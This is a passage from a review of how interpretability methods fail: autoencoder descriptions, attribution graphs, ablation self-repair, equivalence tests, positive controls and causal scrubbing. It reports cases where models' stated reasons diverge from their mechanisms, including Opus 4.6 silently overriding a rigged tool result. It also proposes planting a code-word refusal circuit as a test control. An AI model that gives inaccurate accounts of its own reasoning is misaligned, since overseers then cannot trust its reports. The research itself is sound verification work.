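The comparison assumes that what the describer wrote is true, but Lek and colleagues found that the text supported only about 7% of the claims made by the released autoencoder for this model. Some of the rivals may have replaced one false claim with another, leaving no true claim to pick. The result is still strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't validate single claims, because changing one barely affects the rebuilder's output. It doesn't show how well the rebuilder would separate claims known to be true from false ones. It also doesn't cover claims about what the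 model is planning, because all the changed claims were about the conversation.

### Training for fewer false claims

Lek and colleagues changed the reward in a new method, Flow-NLA. In the original method, the rebuilder makes a single guess, so some useful information in a description doesn't raise the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is no better than it would be without the description. In Flow-NLA, the rebuilder also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" shows that it came from "right", which raises the describer's reward.

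This explains why the new reward favours more informative text, but not why the text should be truer. In practice, the share of claims without support in the text did fall:

| Target model | Released by Anthropic | Retrained with the original reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

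The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions. Even so, most of their claims still had no support.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims during the last 50 steps of training. A language model compared each description with the text, rewarding claims that were verifiably true and penalising those that were verifiably false. This made the claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers used the reward throughout training, the describer avoided false claims by writing vague, heavily hedged descriptions. The reward applies only to claims that a judge can check against the text, so it doesn't directly train the describer to be accurate about the model's reasoning. Readers may still find claims about reasoning more credible when the details around them are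 correct.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal information that the model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the date of a book extract, the age of a blogger and the first language of an essay writer. The model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text for almost every wording of the question. This is good evidence that the descriptions do more than repeat the text.

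They had less success with questions about why a model gave an answer. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after a misleading hint, and the researchers removed the hint to find out whether it had caused the error. Early in training, the descriptions gave some indication of whether it had, but they did not get better at this with longer training or an improved autoencoder. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several methods that read activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than using the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, even a describer that reads an activation accurately may be unable to tell what caused an answer.

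### A model's own account of its reasons

The simplest way to find out how a model reached an answer is to ask it. This assumes that the model's explanation describes the process that produced the answer. Testing this requires a separate record of that process, which an attribution graph can provide.

To draw such a graph, researchers train a transparent replacement for the model's MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLPs' outputs. The graph then shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. In Anthropic's work, the replacement matched the original model's output in only about half of cases, so a graph is a hypothesis about the original model.

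Interventions on the original model can test the hypothesis. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard this kind of test as the best available standard because a wrong explanation would have failed it.

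Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit must be 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, the last digit is enough to identify 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

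The explanation gives a correct way to do the sum and is partly right about the model, since the 6 and the 9 do determine the last digit. But it describes carrying a 1 where the graph shows an estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, while training directly shaped its method for adding numbers. If so, the model would describe the school method when asked "How did you get that?", whether or not it had used it. Šekrst and Geld compare this with findings from psychology that people's accounts of their own reasons can differ from the processes that govern their behaviour.

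In a later case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to check an autoencoder's description. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's 92 did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but doesn't test their interpretation of the model's motive.

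## Ablations without effect: when a mechanism can be called absent

Interpretability tools can seem to reveal a mechanism that a model lacks, or miss one that it has. Suppose a researcher ablates the attention heads that are supposed to copy the name "Mary", and the model still answers "Mary". Those heads may never have copied the name, other heads may have started copying it after the ablation, or the test may have been too weak to detect a change. The researcher needs evidence against the last two explanations before concluding that the model has no such mechanism and that the question's assumption was wrong.

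### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues identified backup name movers in GPT-2 small that take over when the regular ones are removed. Judging the regular name movers only by the damage from removing them would therefore underestimate their role.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of compensation by comparing a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit of the answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although you would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

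A network with one line of arithmetic shows two ways this can happen. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u:

- With a backup, f is normally 0, but becomes u if x is set to 0. The output is u either way.
- With erasure, f is always −x. The output is always 0.

Setting x to 0 doesn't change the output of either network, so this ablation can't distinguish the network with a backup, where x supplies the whole answer, from the network with erasure, where x supplies none of it.

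McGrath and colleagues studied a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally make the top answer less likely, also did so less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

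Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

### How partial and noisy the repair is

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text from the training data. They defined

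self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation.

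Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale S' is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified:

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

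Another part comes from erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but that these neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron in the last layer was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

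Corrections like these also happen without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern developed during training, and the correction grew or shrank with the previous layer's contribution. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be the loss of an ordinary correction once its target is ablated. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain the backup name movers.

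The backups seem to do more than fill in for the regular name movers, since Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in other kinds of text. The backups also began copying when they received the activations that the regular name movers normally read. Perhaps both groups respond to a signal that a name still needs to be copied, and the regular name movers usually remove that signal before the backups read it.

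Researchers can account for self-repair by ablating several components together. In the two-pathway network, removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the output. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can also measure direct effects, or hold the normalisation scale and later components fixed during the ablation.

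Rushing and Nanda note that partial repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually still stand out. This is less reassuring when claiming that a mechanism is absent, since the claim is false if the mechanism exists and the model fully compensates for its ablation.

### Showing that an effect is small

Many negative results fail to show that a mechanism is absent. A standard significance test takes "no effect" as its null hypothesis, and failing to reject it may only mean that there was too little data.

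Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, and the researchers decided in advance that they would care about a change of 2 points or more in either direction. This threshold is the smallest effect of interest. Whether they can call the effect absent depends on the uncertainty:

| | Margin of ±0.4 | Margin of ±6 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the drop | 0.1 to 0.9 points | −5.5 to 6.5 points |
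| Standard test (null: no change) | rejected | not rejected |
| Equivalence test (null: a change of at least 2 points) | rejected | not rejected |
| Conclusion | there is an effect, but a negligible one | the data can't tell |

The standard test is misleading in both columns. The effect is statistically significant in the precise experiment but not in the one whose results are compatible with a drop of 6 points.

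An equivalence test makes a meaningful effect the null hypothesis, so rejecting it supports absence. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a drop of 2 points and one against a rise of 2 points, and both have to reject. The drop is harder to exclude here. If the margin of error is ±0.4, the standard error is 0.4/1.96, or 0.20 points, and the estimated drop is more than seven standard errors below 2. If the margin is ±6, the standard error is 3.06 points, the estimated drop is only 0.49 standard errors below 2, and p is about 0.31.

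Researchers can work out beforehand whether an experiment has enough power to show absence. If the ablation changes whether the answer is right on a share d of n prompts, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(d/n). With d at 10%, about 107 prompts give the margin of ±6 points, and a margin of ±0.4 points takes about 24,000. If the true drop is 0.5 points, an equivalence test at the 5% level needs about 2,700 prompts for an 80% chance of success. With 100 prompts, the test has practically no chance of success, so it could not have supported a claim of absence.

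Even the precise result shows only that this ablation has little total effect on accuracy. If other components compensated for the ablated heads, those heads may still do the job in the intact model.

Whether an ablation appears to have an effect also depends on the measure. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) removed nine heads from Pythia 1B. The average loss rose by only 0.05, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1% and the correct token's logit fell by 3.0. Xu attributes the small change in loss to later layers that partly rebuild what the heads had supplied. The drop in the logit alone would be weak evidence of harm, because lowering every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the drop in accuracy confirms that removing the heads made the model's predictions worse.

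### Checking that the method can find something

A positive control shows whether a method can detect a mechanism that is known to be present. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a measure of how much of a direction lies within a small set of chosen directions. The measure indicated that the mechanism was absent at the position where the model makes its decision. But the positive control scored lower than a random direction, so the measure couldn't have detected the mechanism there even if it had been present. The note recommends testing each instrument on a series of positive controls and calculating statistical power before running an experiment.

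*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) includes a similar check in its standard for claims about how models explain themselves. The standard compares the proposed components with random ones of the same kind from the same layers. On a separate part of the data, the effect must also be large enough relative to its spread and to the effect of the random components.

The best positive controls are models in which researchers have planted the mechanism. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool for doing this, which compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer. But unlike trained models, compiled models have no superposition, and most of their weights and activations are zero.

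Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic models around known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to particular heads or MLPs, then trained the network on three objectives:

1. It should give the right answers.
2. Swapping an assigned component's activation should change the output as the program predicts.
3. Swapping any other component's activation should leave the output unchanged.

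Without the third objective, components outside the planted circuit can perform part of the computation. The main models passed both kinds of swap 100% of the time on validation data. The full collection has 86 models, including one that performs a simplified version of the Mary and John task.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, did better than a method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, did poorly. A variant of it that averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, was competitive with ACDC.

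The ranking was almost the reverse on GPT-2 small. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, reports that three versions of edge attribution patching, including the plain one, recovered 60% to 67% of the heads in the published circuit for the Mary and John task. ACDC recovered 13%. This was one run at one circuit size, but it shows that success on one model may not carry over to another. A method that misses most of a known circuit also can't be used to show that a circuit is absent.

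A published circuit is a less reliable control than a planted one because it may be wrong or incomplete. Geng and colleagues tested the published circuit for predicting argument names in Python documentation. It gave the same answer as the full model only 34% of the time, and several automated methods found circuits of the same size that did better.

Planted circuits have a different limitation. The second objective requires a swap to change the output as the program specifies, so training would tend to remove any backup that undid the change. Finding the circuits in InterpBench therefore doesn't show that a method can find a mechanism protected by self-repair.

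### A candidate whose removal helped

A candidate mechanism can pass a statistical screen and still fail when researchers remove it. Xu looked for groups of attention heads that work together in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs. Using 2,000 passages, Xu grouped heads that tended to focus their attention sharply on the same passages.

Across all passages, the groups were unrelated to an existing classification of the heads by function. Xu then sorted the passages by which experts the model had used. Within one set of 637 passages, agreement between the groups and the classification rose to 0.191, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As a null model, Xu split the passages at random ten times and recorded the best agreement each time. These values averaged 0.085, and none reached 0.191, which was 3.05 standard deviations above their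 average.

Xu's result is weaker than it sounds. Xu reports that the share of random splits that did as well was zero, but there were only ten splits. The Monte Carlo test adds 1 to both the count and the total, which gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, the lowest value ten random splits can give.

The most distinct group in this set had 22 heads. If they formed a circuit that the model needed for these passages, removing them should have raised the loss. Instead, the loss fell by 0.65 on the 637 passages and by 1.25 on the others. Removing random sets of 22 heads lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. The same test had supported four groups of heads in two ordinary models, one of them only weakly, so it can return a positive result.

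Xu concludes that the heads are not a circuit, and the loss is good evidence that they don't help the model predict these passages. But the heads do affect its output. Removing them lowered the logit of the right token by 1.52 on the 637 passages. That counts as damage under Xu's own criteria, although Xu describes it as a change in the wrong direction. Loss can improve while the right token's logit falls if the logits of other tokens fall further. Xu's method has limits too, because it set the heads' outputs to zero, which can disrupt a model in unnatural ways, and used only five random sets for comparison.

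Xu says that evidence against a circuit is much rarer in interpretability research than evidence for one, but gives no figures, and there doesn't seem to be a published count. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which calls for shared reviewing guidelines, cites a 2024 position paper by Karl and colleagues on embracing negative results in machine learning. Some negative findings are published, such as Google DeepMind's on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders. If many others are not, the published p-values are hard to interpret. Twenty searches for mechanisms that don't exist will produce one significant result on average at the 5% level, and that may be the only result published.

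### Arithmetic without a single procedure

A claim of absence is more convincing if researchers can show what the model does instead. The question "Which algorithm does a language model use to add?" assumes that the model uses one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the models studied combine many simple rules, rather than following a general procedure or simply recalling memorised sums.

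Their main example was Llama3-8B, which represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token. They first used activation patching to find a circuit for problems such as "226 − 68 =". When they replaced activations outside the circuit with averages, it kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. They could decode the answer with probes only at the final position and only from layer 16 onwards, so they examined the MLP neurons there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly.

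Many of these neurons followed recognisable patterns. For example, one activated when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Combining such patterns narrows the possible answers. If another neuron promotes results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and further patterns can single out 158.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. They counted a match when the inputs that most strongly activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with the inputs the rule covered. With many rules to choose from, some neurons could match one by chance, so the ablations are stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The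 drop was only partial because other rules still favoured the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem than when they removed the same number from unrelated rules.

They also tested whether an earlier mechanism had existed and then disappeared. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every training checkpoint they examined, starting with the first at which the model was good at arithmetic. They therefore found no sign of a separate method that the rules later replaced.

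*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found more order in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as angles on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Angles can be added like hours on a clock. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of the sum, 95.

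To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activations for one of the numbers with a version built only from the line and circles. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size. A version fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the fit's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and they accept that this procedure may be one of several.

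The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 would respond to sums with a particular last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a rule. Their experiments show that many neurons contribute partly independent evidence, but don't rule out a common procedure that organises them.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita provide further evidence that the neurons matter in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026). In three Llama-3 models, they found a shared set of important neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. When the largest model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected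 almost none.

The copied activations came from late layers, where a probe can already read the answer, so copying them may have just transferred the answer. The transfer is therefore good evidence that the neurons affect the output, but weak evidence that they follow the proposed rules. On average across the four operations, only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, although the partial overlap was well above chance.

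The evidence therefore counts against a single procedure like the one taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying. It is weaker evidence that the models use no algorithm at all. It also comes from models that read several digits as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read each digit separately might work differently.

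## How the cases compare and which check catches which failure

The nine cases go wrong at different points, so no single check would have caught every problem. The table compares them by the four assumptions behind a question about a mechanism: the model does what the question describes (existence), a limited part of the model does it (localisation), only one account fits (uniqueness), and the behaviour depends on the mechanism (use).

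| Question | Failed or untested assumption | Check that revealed it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input decided the output? | Localisation, and that credit divides into separate shares | Random weights; changing the input directly | Gradients for very small changes; tests of a few chosen features |
| Does the network encode this property? | Use; also existence, if the claim is that training created the encoding | Random labels, random networks, deleting the property | BERT's middle layers make parts of speech easier to read, and its predictions depend on them somewhat |
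| What does the model believe? | Uniqueness; existence of beliefs left open | Irrelevant added words, negated statements, role-play | Directions that separate true from false statements on several subjects |
| Which features does the network have? | Uniqueness | Random networks, partly frozen autoencoders, artificial data | Features that suggest hypotheses; training does make them easier to label |
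| Where does the model store a fact or variable? | Localisation and use | Editing untraced layers; patching a random layer | Edits that work; a residual stream direction for name position |
| Which part of GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentences? | Uniqueness; localisation in part | The model's own errors; varied search settings | The roles of the main groups of heads in correct answers |
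| Which algorithm does the network run? | Uniqueness | Flexible maps on random networks; new names | Rotations that picked the right algorithm in purpose-built networks |
| What does this activation reveal about the model's thinking? | Existence of the secret or reason in the question; that the answer comes from the activation | Running the tool without activations; identical words in different contexts | Recovery of some planted secrets; broad themes |
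| Does an ablation without effect show that a mechanism is absent? | That a component the model uses would be missed | Direct effects, equivalence tests, positive controls | Evidence against a single digit-by-digit method of addition |

Random weights helped expose the problem in saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, patching and causal abstraction. Truth probes needed a different check because the models had been trained and did carry the information. Adding words such as "Banana" showed that the probes had found something else.

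### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error means that the result would change with a new sample, random seed or setting. The salmon's active voxels are an example, since they came from noise.
- Misspecification is poor fit. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind misses much of what the network does, as when a linear probe for black, white and empty squares in Othello-GPT did worse than ignoring all flips.
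- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The quantity measured may not match the claim. A researcher might show that a probe can read the tense of a verb, then conclude that the network uses tense.

More data cures only estimation error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach confidence intervals to scores from interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over n independent tests, the simplest 95% interval extends

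√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

on either side of the average. If a circuit passes 90% of 1,000 tests, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. This interval isn't valid if the researcher watches the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee's simplest correction for repeated checking widens the margin to 9.5 points, although a more efficient version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments.

The method also requires researchers to state which interventions the score covers, because an explanation may hold when they swap a few variables but fail when they swap half of them. But if two explanations both pass 90% of the tests, more data will only narrow both intervals around 90%.

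### Weak evidence and redundant mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names underspecification as one of two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification means the evidence is too weak to distinguish between the candidate explanations. It mainly affects methods that predict something, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. For example, a truth probe and a probe that counts letters can reach the same loss on yes-no questions. The remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed.

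The other source is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient. Restricting the explanations can then make the problem worse, as a preference for small circuits did in the network with two copies of its input. The remedy is more targeted interventions.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found signs of overdetermination in three small language models. Yavuz used two-step questions. To reach "Scar", for instance, a model first had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

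Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. A researcher who found only one of them could easily have called it the mechanism. Yavuz measured the effect of these separate subsets on logits but did not check the generated text.

Whether a method is predictive or causal doesn't determine which of the two remedies it needs. Causal abstraction relies on interventions, but flexible alignment maps still let it fit algorithms that the network didn't run. Restricting the maps to rotations, which is the remedy for underspecification, helped.

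### What a random-weight comparison misses

Suppose a chat model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, and two researchers disagree about why. One thinks the model detects harmful intent, and the other thinks it detects the word "bomb". Each picks some activations, swaps them between prompts, and counts how often the model then refuses or complies as predicted. If every harmful test prompt contains the word and no harmless one does, the researchers will make the same predictions.

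Both accounts might be right 95% of the time on the real model and at most 60% of the time on each of 100 random-weight networks. Each would then get a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. This is good evidence that training contributed to the result, but it doesn't favour either account. A request for a bath bomb recipe would help decide between them, because only the account based on the word "bomb" predicts a refusal.

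The comparison with random networks can also miss poor fit, since an account that was right only 65% of the time would still beat all 100 of them. It catches some mismatches between measurement and claim, such as crediting training with information that random layers pass along just as well. But a probe can beat every random network even if the trained network doesn't use what the probe detects. The comparison also catches only some estimation error. It can expose a search that succeeds on any network, but it doesn't show whether a second run on the real model would return the same circuit.

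Comparisons with random components have similar limits. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero while Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities. This shrank the logit gap between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model needed the neurons, but the experiment gave no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

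A badly matched comparison can reverse the result. Mahale turned each circuit for the Mary and John task into a short statement of its size and main location. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of analyses, compared with 68% when random circuits replaced the real ones, so the real circuits looked less consistent than chance. But random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touched every component, so they all produced the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones were more consistent than the random ones.

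### Causal scrubbing

A more demanding approach is to state an explanation precisely enough that a test can reject it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, does this by working out which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Suppose the hypothesis for the Mary and John task is that certain heads pass on only whether the repeated name came first or second. The test works as follows:

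1. Choose a sentence at random.
2. Replace those heads' output with their output on another sentence where the repeated name has the same position, whatever the names are.
3. Replace the output of every part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its output on a random sentence.
4. Apply the same rules to the inputs of each part, working back to the start of the network.
5. Repeat for many sentences and compare the performance with the original model's.

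If the heads also pass on the name itself, as Wang and colleagues found, the swaps remove that information and performance should fall.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where the original model scores 100% and random labels give 0%, a hypothesis about its attention heads scored 84% to 88% with two of its three claims and 72% with all three. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of how induction heads continue repeated sequences scored 35%, and a revised account scored 86%.

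These scores are hard to compare because a vague hypothesis permits fewer swaps. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one unexplained step would score 100%. The revisions to the induction account let more information through, so some of the improvement in its score may have come from an easier test.

A false hypothesis can also pass. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, such as harmful intent and the word "bomb". It can overrate an explanation that leaves out components working against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

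Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its negative results had led the team to abandon interpretability research. He thought few others had adopted it, partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on very small models.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions compare outputs without directly checking the intermediate steps. They instead translate the network's activations into the terms of the explanation after each step and check that the result matches the explanation. They test each step separately and also the whole sequence up to that point, because small errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the sequence could be wrong on every input.

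### Declared assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a reporting rule modelled on econometrics. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. For activation patching, one such condition is that the proposed circuit contains every relevant route. Under the rule, a paper would:

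- state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list the assumptions in a separate section;
- test each core assumption, or state what would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found no such section in any of them. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and four did not state them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. One person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the figures don't estimate how common the problem is.

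A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But its two coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, so they would have missed one in the main text. They judged that between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The audits support the modest conclusion that stating assumptions explicitly is not standard practice.

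Mahale proposes a stricter rule for explanations that companies might file under the EU's AI Act. At least 80% of the defensible analyses would have to produce the same statement, or up to 95% under stricter versions. For the Mary and John circuit, 41% produced the most common statement. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, still left 59% of pairs in disagreement.

### Pearl's ladder

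Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. They use a hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sets out. Its three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual, and answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Applied to refusal, the questions are:

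- Association: do certain activations predict that the model will refuse?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- Counterfactual: when a particular jailbreak succeeded, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse?

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about specific activations. A network is deterministic once its random draws are fixed, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens. Claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the harm", are harder to verify because someone must first establish which activations represent that recognition.

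In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level than the method supported. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations. Agreement across seven language models was moderate. People set up checks against the original text for 12 papers.

The study coded phrases like "the circuit" as counterfactual claims. Yet Joshi and colleagues themselves treat uniqueness as a separate problem, since the results of interventions can be consistent with several circuits. Excluding gaps that rested only on this conventional wording lowered the figure to 47%. Both figures describe how readers might interpret the claims, so neither shows that half the findings are wrong.

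### Objections to stricter tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory research from the need for a null model, because requiring one for every idea would hamper that research. For instance, descriptions that mentioned Russian led researchers to faulty training examples. Once the researchers had found those examples, the discovery no longer depended on the descriptions being accurate. The exemption stops applying when a paper presents the original hunch as a finding.

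Some researchers would judge interpretability by its usefulness instead. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed choosing measurable tasks on which success would bring progress towards a larger goal. Shlegeris also recommends measuring performance on practical tasks rather than faithfulness. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over only if the evidence rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere.

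This reply is strongest for situations that nobody can test in advance. An engineer with plenty of real user requests can measure how well a refusal detector works without knowing the mechanism. For new or very rare attacks, there may be no examples to test it on, so a correct account of the mechanism would be more valuable.

Others hold that a network runs one true algorithm, even if it is hard to single out. Geiger and colleagues describe the field's aim as finding algorithms that are faithful simplifications of what a network does. On that view, researchers have more reason to test rival explanations, since at most one of two incompatible explanations can be correct.

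Better methods may also solve these problems without a general statistical framework. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the improvements, such as limiting the capacity of probes and adding random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one method at a time. Better methods can help, as TopK autoencoders did on artificial data, but the researchers could see this only because they had built the data and knew the right answer. Activation oracles, a much newer tool, still name secrets and reasons that aren't there.

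### Checking a refusal circuit

Suppose a researcher asks, "Which circuit makes this model refuse?" A sensible order starts with cheap checks that could make the rest unnecessary:

1. **Check that the model itself refuses, and what it refuses.** Turn off any external filter, remove hidden instructions, and sample each prompt several times. Include harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. If a separate filter produces all the refusals, withdraw the question, because no circuit in the model is responsible. If the model refuses the Python question as often as harmful ones, ask instead how it detects alarming words.
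2. **Set the standard before searching.** Specify the prompts, the interventions, the score and the smallest effect of interest. The researcher might require a circuit with at most 5% of the model's edges to reproduce at least 90% of its decisions to refuse or comply. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but fixing them now prevents the researcher from lowering them later.
3. **Test the search on a planted circuit.** Train a copy of the model to refuse after a code word, using known components. If the search misses them, improve it before drawing any conclusion about the original model.
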